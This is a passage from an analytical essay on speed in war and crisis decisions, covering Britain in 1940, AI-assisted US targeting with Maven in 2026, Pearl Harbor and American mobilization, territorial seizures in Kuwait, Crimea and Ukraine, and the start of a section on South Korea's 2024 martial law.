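This defense answers the charge that Boyd cared only about speed, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because whenever the faster side loses, someone can blame poor orientation. A fair test would measure both sides' response times, and the accuracy of their beliefs about each other, before anyone knew who had won. The idea still helps explain what went wrong. Lafontaine was too slow on the night of 13 May, whereas Flavigny was in position the next afternoon but misjudged the enemy. Better radios might have saved Lafontaine several hours,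 but they would have helped Flavigny only if he had received accurate reports over them.

### Britain stays in the war

Germany had broken the French army in six weeks, but it could not send its tanks across the Channel. Gamelin had advanced into Belgium partly because he feared that Britain would leave the war if Germany took the Low Countries, but Britain fought on after Germany took them.

British planners had expected a war of about three years, in which they would defend themselves at first and go on the offensive later, in alliance with the United States. The French had also planned for a long war, but they could not survive its first stage. Britain could, and American rearmament later helped supply the means for the offensive. Within days of the Meuse crossing it was too late to save the French army, but the Allies were still able to reverse the conquest of France in 1944. Germany's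 speed won the campaign but did not secure the conquest, because Britain and its later allies were willing to make very large sacrifices to undo it.

### AI and military decisions in 2026

The United States now uses AI to shorten parts of the decision cycle, mainly through the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests aircraft or weapons to strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large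 language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards.

Much of this gain comes from the observing step. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. With Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The smaller team matched the earlier one's performance, so this was a hundredfold saving in labor, not a hundredfold increase in speed.

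*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the standard American process for planning a day of air strikes, which still takes 72 hours, and suggests where AI could speed it up.

| Stage | Hours before the day's operations | What AI could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | Not examined |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Replace the separate spreadsheets that commands struggle to keep consistent |
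| Assigning weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | Draft a schedule in minutes, for people to review over a few hours |
| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Produce most of the documents automatically |

The stages overlap, so speeding up one saves less time than it might seem to. If choosing targets took no time, the next stage could start at hour 60 instead of hour 48. The whole process would still take 60 hours if the later stages took as long as they do now.

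Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that getting the data is harder than building the planning software, since delivery companies already solve similar scheduling problems every day. A planning system might find two aircraft and two pilots for a mission and still not show whether the pilots are qualified to use the required missile, because only their squadron keeps that record. Units are often reluctant to share such records, and the Pentagon has been trying to change this for twenty years. Faster targeting also creates shortages elsewhere, because artillery uses up its ammunition sooner.

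The totals from the war with Iran also suggest that targeting was no longer the main limit. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's AI chief said American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total and far below the 5,000 that Maven can reportedly process. Commanders may have run short of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets, or may have chosen to slow down. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war also revealed a need for better longer-range planning, with operations planned against a 90-day picture.

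Shorter cycles leave less time to catch mistakes. Manson warns that the people approving strikes are losing the ability to check the system's output, even though commanders still make the final decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people tend to trust a computer's answer too much, that image classifiers can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and that leaders who see one step speed up may demand faster human judgment as well. They also point out that the slow method has its own dangers, since a planner with an old spreadsheet may order a strike on a site that has since moved to the protected list. A shared, up-to-date system could prevent that.

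Speed may also make a crisis more likely to escalate. Boyd wanted to confuse opponents until they "over and under react", as he wrote in one of his slides. This may help to win a battle, but an overreaction by a nuclear power could be catastrophic. An opponent who expects to have only minutes to respond may give junior officers the authority to fire, or commit in advance to a response that begins at the first warning. Either choice leaves less time to find out that the warning was false. Two governments could each have sensible reasons to speed up and still end up with too little time to talk to each other. Requiring human approval at least gives someone a chance to halt the response, which is often not possible with automated trading systems and computer worms.

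## Japan's surprise attack of 1941 and American mobilization

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, and sank or wrecked five of the eight battleships there. Over the next four months Japan conquered most of Southeast Asia and a wide arc of Pacific islands, all of which it lost when it surrendered in 1945. Its leaders had known from the start that the United States had far more industry, and they hoped to finish the war before American production could determine the outcome.

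### Japan's bet on time

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and it bought its oil from countries that opposed the war. When Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. Britain and the Dutch supported him, and together they cut off most of Japan's oil supply. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that the navy's chief of staff told the emperor the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. The head of the planning board expected the blockade to ruin Japan within two years.

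Japan decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) drew on interviews with Japan's surviving leaders and on their records. According to the report, Japan expected to occupy the Indies, Malaya, the Philippines, Burma and a ring of islands within three or four months. It assumed that the United States could not go on the offensive for 18 months to two years, which would give Japan time to build airfields, fortify the perimeter, and ship home oil, rubber and metals. Japan expected the Americans to then decide that reconquest was not worth the effort and accept a settlement that left it a good part of its gains.

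None of Japan's responsible leaders thought it could invade the United States. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, warned that taking Guam and the Philippines, or even Hawaii and San Francisco, would not bring victory, because Japan would have to march into Washington and dictate terms in the White House. He still threatened to resign unless the navy adopted his plan, because he believed Japan's advance south would fail if the American fleet was intact.

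Waiting seemed even riskier to Japanese planners, who thought that by March 1942 American naval strength and reinforcements in the Philippines would make the plan extremely hazardous, if not impossible. American officers wanted a delay for the same reason. In November, Brigadier General Leonard Gerow argued that even a temporary peace would let them finish their defenses in the Philippines. Officials drafted a truce, but Roosevelt dropped it after China and Britain objected. American preparations therefore led Japan to hurry, but were still far from sufficient to stop it.

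### Failing to notice and failing to act

American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and by late November Washington knew that war was close. On 27 November the Navy sent its Pacific commanders "a war warning" and told them to expect a Japanese move within days. The warning listed the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula (north of Malaya) and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii.

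*Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) treats surprise as a matter of degree, since a government can be wrong about whether, when, where or how an attack will come. In December 1941 the Americans were right that an attack was coming and nearly right about when, but badly wrong about Hawaii. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) likewise objects to sorting warnings into simple successes and failures.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation of why the attack on Hawaii came as a surprise. She distinguished "signals", the clues that pointed to the real attack, from "noise", the far more numerous clues that pointed elsewhere. The American ambassador in Tokyo had reported talk of an attack on Pearl Harbor as early as January 1941. But other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier alarms had come to nothing, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*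 recounts. The clues were also scattered among several agencies. Wohlstetter writes in *Pearl Harbor* that bureaucracy delayed some of them and secrecy kept others from people who could have used them. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win. In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of problem "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of preparing for a few familiar dangers.

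Betts is more concerned with governments that have good warning and still don't respond. Stalin had abundant evidence in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, but he thought he could prevent an attack by taking no defensive measures that might provoke one. Leaders also put off acting because an alert is expensive and the evidence may look better tomorrow. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes Schelling's observation that people cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

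*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* formally models the choice between warning now and waiting to learn more. Suppose the fuel use and crew fatigue from an alert count as 1 unit of harm, and an attack would do 50 more units of harm to a base that is not on alert. The alert is worth ordering if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 50, or 2 percent. A commander who waits until an attack is more likely than not waits for a probability 25 times as high. The true threshold is higher than 2 percent, because an alert may provoke the enemy and repeated false alarms make crews take alerts less seriously.

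The main failure in Hawaii was not noticing that an attack was coming, though commanders there also responded poorly to the warnings they had. Washington had told the Army in Hawaii to carry out reconnaissance without alarming civilians, and had sent a separate message about subversion. The Army commander prepared for sabotage and had aircraft parked close together so they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of 7 December, General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote a last warning, which was sent by commercial telegraph. A bicycle messenger was still taking it to the Army's headquarters when the attack began.

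In the Philippines, by contrast, a full air alert was in force on 6 December and troops had taken up positions on the beaches. The Japanese attacked several hours after Pearl Harbor, yet they destroyed many of the American planes on the ground. The Strategic Bombing Survey doubts that the 90 P-40 fighters and 35 B-17 bombers in the islands could have held back the Japanese in any case. Better warning would have reduced the losses of lives, ships and aircraft in December, but it would probably not have saved the Philippines.

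Wohlstetter concluded that defense plans must work without certainty about what the enemy will do. The CIA's *Review Pearl Harbor* considers this too gloomy, because the United States had since built an intelligence system that removed many of the weaknesses of 1941. Later events support Wohlstetter's conclusion. Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* lists Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Iran's failure to foresee Israel's strikes of June 2025, and argues that intelligence agencies are not solely responsible for such failures.

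### Two clocks

For four months Japan was ahead of schedule, and each new landing began while the Allies were still responding to the last one. Japan took Guam and Wake in December 1941 and Rabaul, in the Bismarck Archipelago, in January. By early April 1942 it had carried out most of its original plan, with fewer than 15,000 soldiers killed and 381 aircraft lost in the whole campaign.

American strength grew more slowly at first. The ship counts below come from the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-*, and the aircraft figures from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of tables in the Army Air Forces' statistical digest.

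| Date | Active Navy ships | Surface warships | Fleet carriers | Military aircraft accepted that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 478 | 237 | 6 | 6,028 |
| 7 December 1941 | 790 | 225 | 7 | 19,445 |
| End of 1942 | 1,782 | 282 | 4 | 47,675 |
| End of 1943 | 3,699 | 635 | 19 | 85,433 |
| End of 1944 | 6,084 | 827 | 25 | 95,272 |

The total number of ships overstates the growth in fighting power, since more than a third of the ships in service at the end of 1944 were amphibious vessels. Aircraft totals overstate it less in later years. The services needed pilots before they could use bombers, so training planes made up nearly half of the planes accepted in 1941, but only 8 percent in 1944. Output of heavy bombers rose from 61 in 1940 to 15,173 in 1944.

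The Navy ended 1942 with fewer fleet carriers than it had when the war began. A year later, 24 months after Pearl Harbor, it had 19, nine of them light carriers converted from cruisers. Japan had therefore predicted fairly accurately that American industry would need 18 months to two years to produce an overwhelming fleet, but it misjudged what the United States could do before then.

In May 1942, American carriers turned back a Japanese invasion force in the Coral Sea. In June they destroyed four Japanese carriers near Midway, an island northwest of Hawaii. Both times, the Navy knew from codebreaking where to concentrate its few ships. Immediately after Midway, Japan had four carriers fit for action, only one of them large, and six under repair or construction. The United States had three large carriers operating in the Pacific and was building or fitting out 13 more, along with 15 smaller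 escort carriers.

On 7 August, eight months after Pearl Harbor, American marines landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands. This time the Japanese were slow to respond. They misjudged the size of the landing and sent a single battalion of 500 men. After the Americans had almost wiped it out, the Japanese sent five more battalions, and then whole divisions. They landed 30,000 troops in all, but by then American aircraft were flying from the island's airfield and could attack supply ships by day.

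Japan had made reconquest easier by continuing to advance. Its early victories encouraged its planners to aim for Midway, the Solomons and eventually Fiji and Samoa, and the Strategic Bombing Survey finds that this delayed the fortification of the original perimeter. In 1866, Bismarck had stopped early to secure what he had won. If Japan had done the same, reconquest would have taken longer and cost more lives, but Japan could not have prevented the United States from building 15 more carriers by the end of 1943.

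### The Two-Ocean Navy Act

The American response had begun long before Japan's attack, and Japan was not the main cause. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, the United States took no further decisive step to rearm between the outbreak of war in Europe in September 1939 and Germany's attack on France eight months later. France's defeat changed this because, if Britain fell too, Germany might gain British shipyards and the United States could face hostile navies in both oceans.

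Roosevelt signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act on 19 July 1940, 27 days after the French armistice. The U.S. Congress' *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940) authorized another 1,325,000 tons of warships, including 385,000 tons of battleships and other capital ships and 200,000 tons of carriers. This increased the planned fleet by about 70 percent. The act also provided for 15,000 naval aircraft, and for up to $250 million to equip shipyards and expand the plants that made guns and armor. The plants mattered because battleship construction depended on the supply of armor as well as on funding.

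The U.S. Navy's *Annual Report of the Secretary of the Navy* (1941) records that 12 private shipyards were building for the Navy in June 1940 and 108 a year later. The Navy then had 697 vessels under construction, including 12 fleet carriers. Congress had authorized some of these vessels in smaller acts of 1938 and June 1940. Employment in airframe plants also grew, from about 59,000 workers in January 1940 to a peak of 936,000 in November 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944).

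The act gave the United States a head start of nearly 17 months. About 41 months passed between its signing and the end of 1943, when the Navy had its 19 fleet carriers. If the program had begun the day after Pearl Harbor and taken equally long, a comparable fleet would have been ready around May 1945. This estimate is rough because Americans built faster once they were at war. GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy* describes a large plant for ship propulsion machinery that was built in a cornfield after the attack and shipped its first unit within eight months of the start of construction. Even so, without those 17 months Japan would have had much more time to strengthen its defenses.

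### Why Japan could not keep its gains

The factories producing this fleet were thousands of kilometers beyond Japan's reach. Even at Pearl Harbor, the attackers concentrated on ships and aircraft and did only incidental damage to the base's industrial plant, according to *Our Navy at War* (King, 1944), the official report of the admiral who commanded the US fleet. None of the American carriers was in port. The Strategic Bombing Survey judges that the loss of the old battleships did not greatly reduce the Navy's ability to fight the Japanese fleet, which was faster and had more carriers anyway. By late 1943, Time reported, the Navy had built 419 combat ships that year and lost 21.

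Japan also needed Americans to prefer a negotiated peace to a long war, and before the attack many might have. Morton cites a Gallup poll from February 1941 in which 56 percent of Americans favored trying to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore, but only 39 percent would risk war to do it. If Japan had attacked only British and Dutch territory, Roosevelt would have had to ask a divided country to fight for other people's colonies. But Japan attacked the United States as well, and Congress declared war the next day.

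Japan's secrecy lengthened the American response lag by hiding the danger to Hawaii until the bombs fell, but the shock of the attack then cut the time Americans needed to agree on war from what might have been months to a single day. The shock also made Americans willing to sacrifice far more to reverse Japan's conquests, which made those conquests harder to consolidate. Small seizures of territory avoid such a shock, and the attacker hopes that none will ever seem worth a war.

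Morton thinks Japan's greatest error was perhaps to attack the United States at all, but that may be too confident. He admits that the polls of American opinion are inconclusive, and opinion had been shifting before December. American warships already had orders to fire on German submarines, and in November Congress repealed parts of the Neutrality Act to let armed merchant ships sail to the ports of countries at war. Japanese leaders were convinced that the United States would fight if they moved south, and American bases in the Philippines lay beside Japan's supply route. Leaving those bases alone would have let Roosevelt choose when to enter the war, but he would probably have entered it later and with less public support, and Japan badly needed the extra time.

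### How often surprise attacks pay off

Japan's experience seems to be common. In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) compared centrally planned surprise attacks by governments between 1950 and 1990. Attackers usually caught their opponents unprepared but rarely achieved their wider aims. The attacks did not deter the victims from fighting back. The most damaging ones led to especially bloody wars, even though surprise attacks are usually meant to weaken the victim's ability or desire to respond.

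Helfstein explains this with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People who have just suffered a large loss tend to take gambles they would otherwise refuse, in the hope of recovering it. A government that has suddenly lost much of its army may therefore fight on when its chances are poor. The theory fits the Pacific war less well than some others, because the Americans had good reason to expect to win.

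The choice of cases limits what such studies can show. Wohlstetter examined only Pearl Harbor. Betts also drew on the German attacks of 1940 and 1941, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, but an attack took place in every case. Crises in which a timely alert persuaded the enemy to call off an attack are hard to find, and so are most of the warnings that turned out to be false. Leaving them out makes warning look less effective than it is and real signals look easier to recognize than they are.

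Helfstein's results also raise the question of whether surprise itself makes the attacker's outcome worse. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, asks why some surprise attacks succeed spectacularly and then end in disaster for the attacker. One likely reason is that surprise appeals most to states that expect to lose a long war. These states would often lose even without surprise, so their defeats do not prove that it hurt them. Japan might have done no better by declaring war first and waiting for the American fleet to arrive.

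Surprise can also win a war if the attacker can finish it quickly. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force, mainly on the ground, on the first morning of the war. The war was over in six days, long before the Soviet Union could replace the aircraft.

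## Seizing territory before others respond: Kuwait, Crimea and Ukraine

Japan in 1941 and Israel in 1967 expected a war and wanted the advantage in its first days. States that take territory now more often seize a small area as a fait accompli and hope to avoid war. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014. Iraq in 1990 and Russia in 2022 tried to take whole countries. Iraq occupied Kuwait for almost seven months, but Russian forces never reached the center of Kyiv.

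### How states have taken territory since 1918

*By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman 2017) counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. Over the same period, only thirteen publicly declared threats led a state to hand over territory.

*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) compares a state to a criminal who wants a rich man's wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back (fait accompli). In the historical data, Altman codes attempts to conquer an entire state as brute force and attempts to seize a small part of one as land grabs, which are used to measure faits accomplis. The invasion of Kuwait therefore counts as brute force and the seizure of Crimea as a fait accompli. Hitler's gain of the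 Sudetenland in 1938 counts as coercion because Czechoslovakia gave it up under threat.

Sorting cases by the size of the target avoids arguments about what a leader privately hoped for, but it puts a state that seizes a province fully expecting a war in the same category as one that is betting it can avoid war.

The figures of 112 and thirteen show that when states have gained land from their adversaries, they have mostly seized it rather than obtained it by threats. They don't show that seizing land works nine times as often as threatening, because both figures count only cases in which territory changed hands. Threats that failed are missing, and so are any made in private.

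Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 conquest attempts from 1918 to 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center. Most of the increase from 112 must come from a broader definition or better records, not new seizures, because the two counts end only eight years apart.

The conquest of entire states has become very rare. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022), an interview with a US Army officer who built on Altman's research, reports four attempts since 1945 to absorb another state by force, compared with 65 limited seizures. North Vietnam succeeded in absorbing South Vietnam, but Iraq's attempt to absorb Kuwait failed.

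Many scholars credit this decline to a norm against taking territory. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, disagrees because seizures of small, ungarrisoned places with few people have not declined, as they should have if states objected to conquest itself. Altman concludes that states have learned to avoid seizures that are likely to cause a war. The Economist, also using Altman's data, describes a steeper decline, with violent bids for territory falling from roughly one a year to almost none. The two accounts may differ mainly over seizures in which nobody fires a shot.

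How often a seizure leads to war depends heavily on what the state seizes. Altman's 2018 slides list 36 island seizures since 1918, of which only one (about 3 percent), Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. The rate of war is probably higher for land borders, because islands are often nearly empty and hard to reach. The Dickey Center reports Altman's finding that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

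These findings are compatible because wars between states are rare. If one in five of the 65 limited seizures led to war, 52 would not have done so, but the other 13 would account for about a third of the roughly forty wars between states since 1945.

Colas, drawing on Altman, says that a vigorous military response during a seizure of territory is often enough to make it fail.

### Why a state might take the risk

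Colas suggests that a state thinking of seizing territory considers the chance that war will follow, its chance of winning that war, and what the war would cost. One way to combine them is

expected gain = (1 − p) × V + p × (q × V − C),

where V is the value of the territory, p the chance that the seizure leads to war, q the chance of keeping the territory if it does, and C the cost of fighting. If the territory is worth 10, a war would cost 40 and the chance of winning is one half, the expected gain is 10 − 45p. The seizure looks worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below about 22 percent.

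The owner of the territory faces a similar calculation. If the owner also values the land at 10 and faces the same odds and cost of war, fighting would recover an expected 5 at a cost of 40. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes how a seizure that only force can undo leaves the victim to start the war, knowing that it would lose more by fighting than by giving in. But the victim may also fear that accepting one loss will invite another, or its public may be too angry to accept it. The calculation omits both considerations, and a state that does the same will underestimate the chance of war.

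A defender can try to raise p, the chance of war. In the example, raising it from 10 to 30 percent turns the attacker's expected gain of 5.5 into an expected loss of 3.5. Altman recommends "tripwires", small forces that could not hold the ground but whose deaths would make it hard for their government to do nothing. Deploying them comes close to committing to a response in advance. The classic case is the Western troops in West Berlin during the Cold War.

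Putting tripwire troops on disputed land can provoke the other side, and Altman doubts that an ally's troops would always be enough to deter an attack. A general promise to defend a country isn't enough either, because an attacker may believe that the country's allies would resist a full invasion but doubt that they would fight over an uninhabited island.

### The three cases compared

| | Kuwait, 1990–91 | Crimea, 2014 | Kyiv, 2022 |
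| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (day 0) | 2 August: Iraq invades | 27 February: armed men seize the regional parliament | 24 February: Russia invades |
| Physical control | About day 2 | Day 25, when Ukraine orders its last troops out | Never |
| First response | Day 0: the UN demands withdrawal | Day 7: the United States authorizes sanctions | Day 0: Ukraine fights, and allies announce sanctions |
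| Effective response | Day 168: air war begins | None | Day 0: Ukrainian fire disrupts the landing at Hostomel airport |
| Outcome | Iraq driven out by day 210 | Russia annexes Crimea on day 19 and keeps it | Russia out of the Kyiv region by day 37 |

### Kuwait: a slow response that worked

Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 deep in debt, and it accused Kuwait of depressing the price of oil by pumping too much. In late July 1990 it assembled about 100,000 troops near the border. American satellites detected them, but several Arab leaders assured Washington that President Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Many American officials who expected an attack thought he would take only a disputed oilfield and two islands. Instead his army took all of Kuwait in about two days, and the emir fled to Saudi Arabia.

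The only urgent part of the response was protecting Saudi ports and airfields. A large army could not free Kuwait without them, and Iraqi tanks were now a few hours' drive from some of them. The first American aircraft and paratroopers began arriving on 8 August, six days after the invasion. They were too few to retake Kuwait and might not have stopped a determined attack on Saudi Arabia, but they made such an attack much riskier. It is uncertain whether Saddam ever planned one. Once the ports and airfields were reasonably safe, the coalition could take its time.

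The coalition took almost six months to prepare to force Iraq out of Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush sent enough troops to defend Saudi Arabia, then in November roughly doubled the force so that it could attack. The Security Council set a deadline of 15 January 1991 for Iraq to leave. Coalition aircraft began bombing on 17 January. The ground offensive started on 24 February and lasted 100 hours.

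Iraq used those months to dig trenches and lay minefields, but the coalition's strength grew much faster. More than 500,000 American troops arrived, including a corps from Germany that the Pentagon could spare because the Cold War was ending. A UN embargo, imposed on 6 August, stopped nearly all of Iraq's oil exports, so the conquest brought in almost no money. The Soviet Union, for years Iraq's main arms supplier, voted with the United States. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

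The coalition could also afford the war. It cost the United States about $61 billion, and other governments repaid most of it. Kuwait's government in exile contributed billions from its investments abroad, which Iraq could not seize.

Seven months was probably close to the limit of what the coalition could manage politically. In January the US Senate approved the use of force by only 52 votes to 47, and many opponents wanted to give the embargo more time. Kuwaitis lived under a brutal occupation during the delay, and retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

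Saddam Hussein might have kept some of his gains if he had seized only part of Kuwait. Other states would have had little reason to send half a million troops to the Gulf if Iraq had occupied only Warbah and Bubiyan, two nearly empty islands. Bismarck had made his gains in 1866 easier to accept by showing restraint towards Austria, but Saddam annexed all of Kuwait, a UN member state, and left its rulers with nothing to bargain over.

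### Crimea: a gain that nobody tried to take back

Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv on the night of 21 February 2014 after months of protests. Six days later, armed men without insignia occupied Crimea's parliament, and a pro-Russian politician took over the regional government. The armed men then took the airports and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Crimea held a referendum under occupation on 16 March, and Russia signed a treaty of annexation two days later. According to Colas, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles of territory, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty.

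In *The Future of Conquest*, Altman (2021) presents Crimea as the model of conquest today. The method fits that model well, since Russia took a limited area and bet that nobody would fight for it. But Crimea was an unusual target because it had two million people and thousands of Ukrainian troops, while most recent seizures involve small populations and undefended ground. The Economist, using separate data, notes that no state had made a large conquest since the late 1970s.

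Russia gained some time by hiding who its soldiers were. It already had thousands of troops at its naval base in Sevastopol, under an agreement with Ukraine, so military trucks on the roads did not prove an invasion had begun. Vladimir Putin claimed on 4 March that the men were local self-defense forces, and admitted only in April that Russian soldiers had backed them. The disguise probably fooled few governments, since American officials were openly calling it an invasion by 2 March, while Ukraine still had troops in its bases. It seems to have mattered more inside those bases, where officers had no clear orders and could not be sure whom they would be shooting at.

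The absence of fighting had a larger effect, because allies find it easier to join a fight than to start one. Ukraine's new government was days old. On 28 February its defense minister told colleagues that he could field about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers in the whole country, while Russia was holding an exercise with 150,000 near the border. The head of Ukraine's security service reported that the Americans and Germans were urging Kyiv not to act, for fear of giving Putin a pretext for a wider invasion. Restraint may well have been sensible.

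Western sanctions were too weak to change Russia's policy. The United States authorized them on 6 March but named the first eleven people only on 17 March, the day after the referendum. The European Union listed 21 people the same day. Measures against Russian banks and oil companies came in July. By then Russia was backing a separatist war in eastern Ukraine, and someone in separatist territory had shot down a Malaysian airliner. European governments had been reluctant to go further in March because they bought about a third of their gas from Russia, and few believed that any sanctions they could agree on would get Crimea back.

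Faster sanctions of the same kind would probably have failed too. Even if the United States and the European Union had sanctioned those 32 people on the first day, Putin would have lost very little by continuing. To reverse the annexation, Ukraine or its partners would have had to threaten something much more serious, most obviously war with a nuclear power.

### Kyiv: a seizure that failed

Putin had much larger aims in 2022. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, notes that Putin had called Ukraine "not even a state" as early as 2008. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier among recent conquests because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. Altman's coding would therefore class it as brute force, like Kuwait, but Russia planned a quick takeover more like Crimea. Airborne troops would take Hostomel airport, on the edge of Kyiv, and transport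 planes would bring in more troops. Russia expected Ukraine's government to flee or fall within days.

American intelligence agencies detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in the autumn of 2021, and Washington publicly released much of what it knew. In January 2022 the CIA's director, William Burns, told President Volodymyr Zelensky that Russia planned to land at Hostomel. Zelensky publicly played down the danger, partly to protect the economy, and called up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion. Ukrainian commanders still moved many aircraft and air-defense units shortly before the attack, and Russian missiles hit several empty positions. Britain had sent Ukraine about 2,000 anti-tank missiles in January. The warnings also gave Western governments months to discuss sanctions. Putin invaded despite the warnings, and they would have helped little if the country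 under threat had not intended to fight.

Russian helicopters landed troops at Hostomel on the first morning of the invasion. Ukrainian national guardsmen fought them on the ground, artillery shelled the runway, and the transport planes that were meant to follow never landed. A Russian column from Belarus secured the airport the next day, but by then it was too damaged to use and Russia had lost the chance of surprise. Ukrainian troops blew up bridges, opened a dam to flood the Irpin river, and ambushed Russian vehicles that were stuck on a few roads. Zelensky stayed in Kyiv. Russia announced on 29 March that it would reduce operations in the north, and by 2 April Ukraine had regained the whole Kyiv region.

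By February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers had spent eight years fighting in the east, largely in response to the events of 2014, and Western officers had trained many of them. Russia's seizure of Crimea had thus helped create the army that Ukraine lacked in March 2014.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments had agreed in outline on many of the financial sanctions and export controls they would impose. The United States and the European Union announced them within two days of the invasion. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, they had taken 18 days to name their first targets. They improvised the most dramatic measure, a freeze on about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, over the first weekend. The ruble then lost roughly a quarter of its value in a day, and the central bank doubled interest rates to 20 percent.

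The sanctions probably worked too slowly to have saved Kyiv. The Russian army was fighting with tanks, fuel and shells it already had, and a shortage of imported microchips takes months to affect the front. The ruble was back at its prewar value by the end of April, and the economy shrank by around 2 percent or less in 2022, when many forecasters had expected 8 or more. Europe kept buying Russian oil by sea until December. The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia and weapons harder to build, but preparing them in advance shortened only the time needed to agree on them, not the time they needed to take effect.

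The threat of sanctions had also failed to deter Putin. He may have expected sanctions like those of 2014, or he may have thought a quick victory would make them pointless.

Events in the south help separate these effects. Russian troops who crossed from Crimea captured the city of Kherson on 2 March, six days into the war. Russia faced the same sanctions there as in the north, and the same intelligence agencies had warned of the invasion. But Ukraine had few troops in the area and failed to destroy key bridges, and the flat, open country was easier to advance through than the forests and marshes near Kyiv. Local defenses and terrain therefore seem to explain why Kherson fell and Kyiv did not. Russia was also able to attack from Crimea only because it had kept the peninsula after seizing it in 2014.

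### What it costs to undo a seizure

Seizing territory quickly helps less when the loser or its allies are able and willing to bear the losses needed to take it back. Argentina took the Falklands in a single day and could hardly have moved faster. The islands were a nearly ideal target for a fait accompli because they had about 1,800 inhabitants and fewer than a hundred British marines, and lay some 13,000 km from Britain. Britain still sent a fleet and retook them 73 days after the invasion, losing 255 lives.

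Nuclear weapons make it much more dangerous for other states to respond, but they don't rule out every kind of help. In 2022, Western governments sent Ukraine weapons but did not send their armies to fight Russia. Colas observed that June that they had already crossed many of the "red lines" Russian officials had warned about, without Russia retaliating. Ukraine used American rocket launchers to cut the supply routes to Kherson and recaptured the city on 11 November, more than eight months after losing it.

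Ukraine had less success in June 2023, when it attacked towards the Sea of Azov and gained little ground against trenches and minefields that Russian troops had spent the winter building. Iraq's defenses in Kuwait had also looked formidable, but the coalition had bombed them for more than five weeks with almost complete control of the air. Ukraine had no such control, so each month of preparation helped Russia much more than it had helped Iraq.

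A state can also consolidate a conquest by winning diplomatic recognition for it. Few governments recognized Russia's annexation of Crimea. This helped keep sanctions in place and preserved Ukraine's legal claim, but it did not force Russian troops to leave. RealClearWorld warns that if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine after the war, and especially if other states recognize the transfer, other powers may be more tempted to try the same. They could then expect to face fewer consequences for seizing territory, even after a long war.

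## South Korea in 2024: martial law reversed in six hours

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament in Seoul. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote to end martial law, and he lifted it before dawn. In Crimea in 2014, by contrast, armed men controlled the regional parliament before its members met. Scholars call a move like Yoon's a self-coup, because a leader already in office is trying to take powers that the constitution denies him.

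Yoon's opponents had won a landslide in the parliamentary election that April. They had since blocked much of his program, cut his budget and moved to impeach several of his officials. In a surprise television address, he accused them of siding with North Korea and declared martial law.

### The night of 3 December

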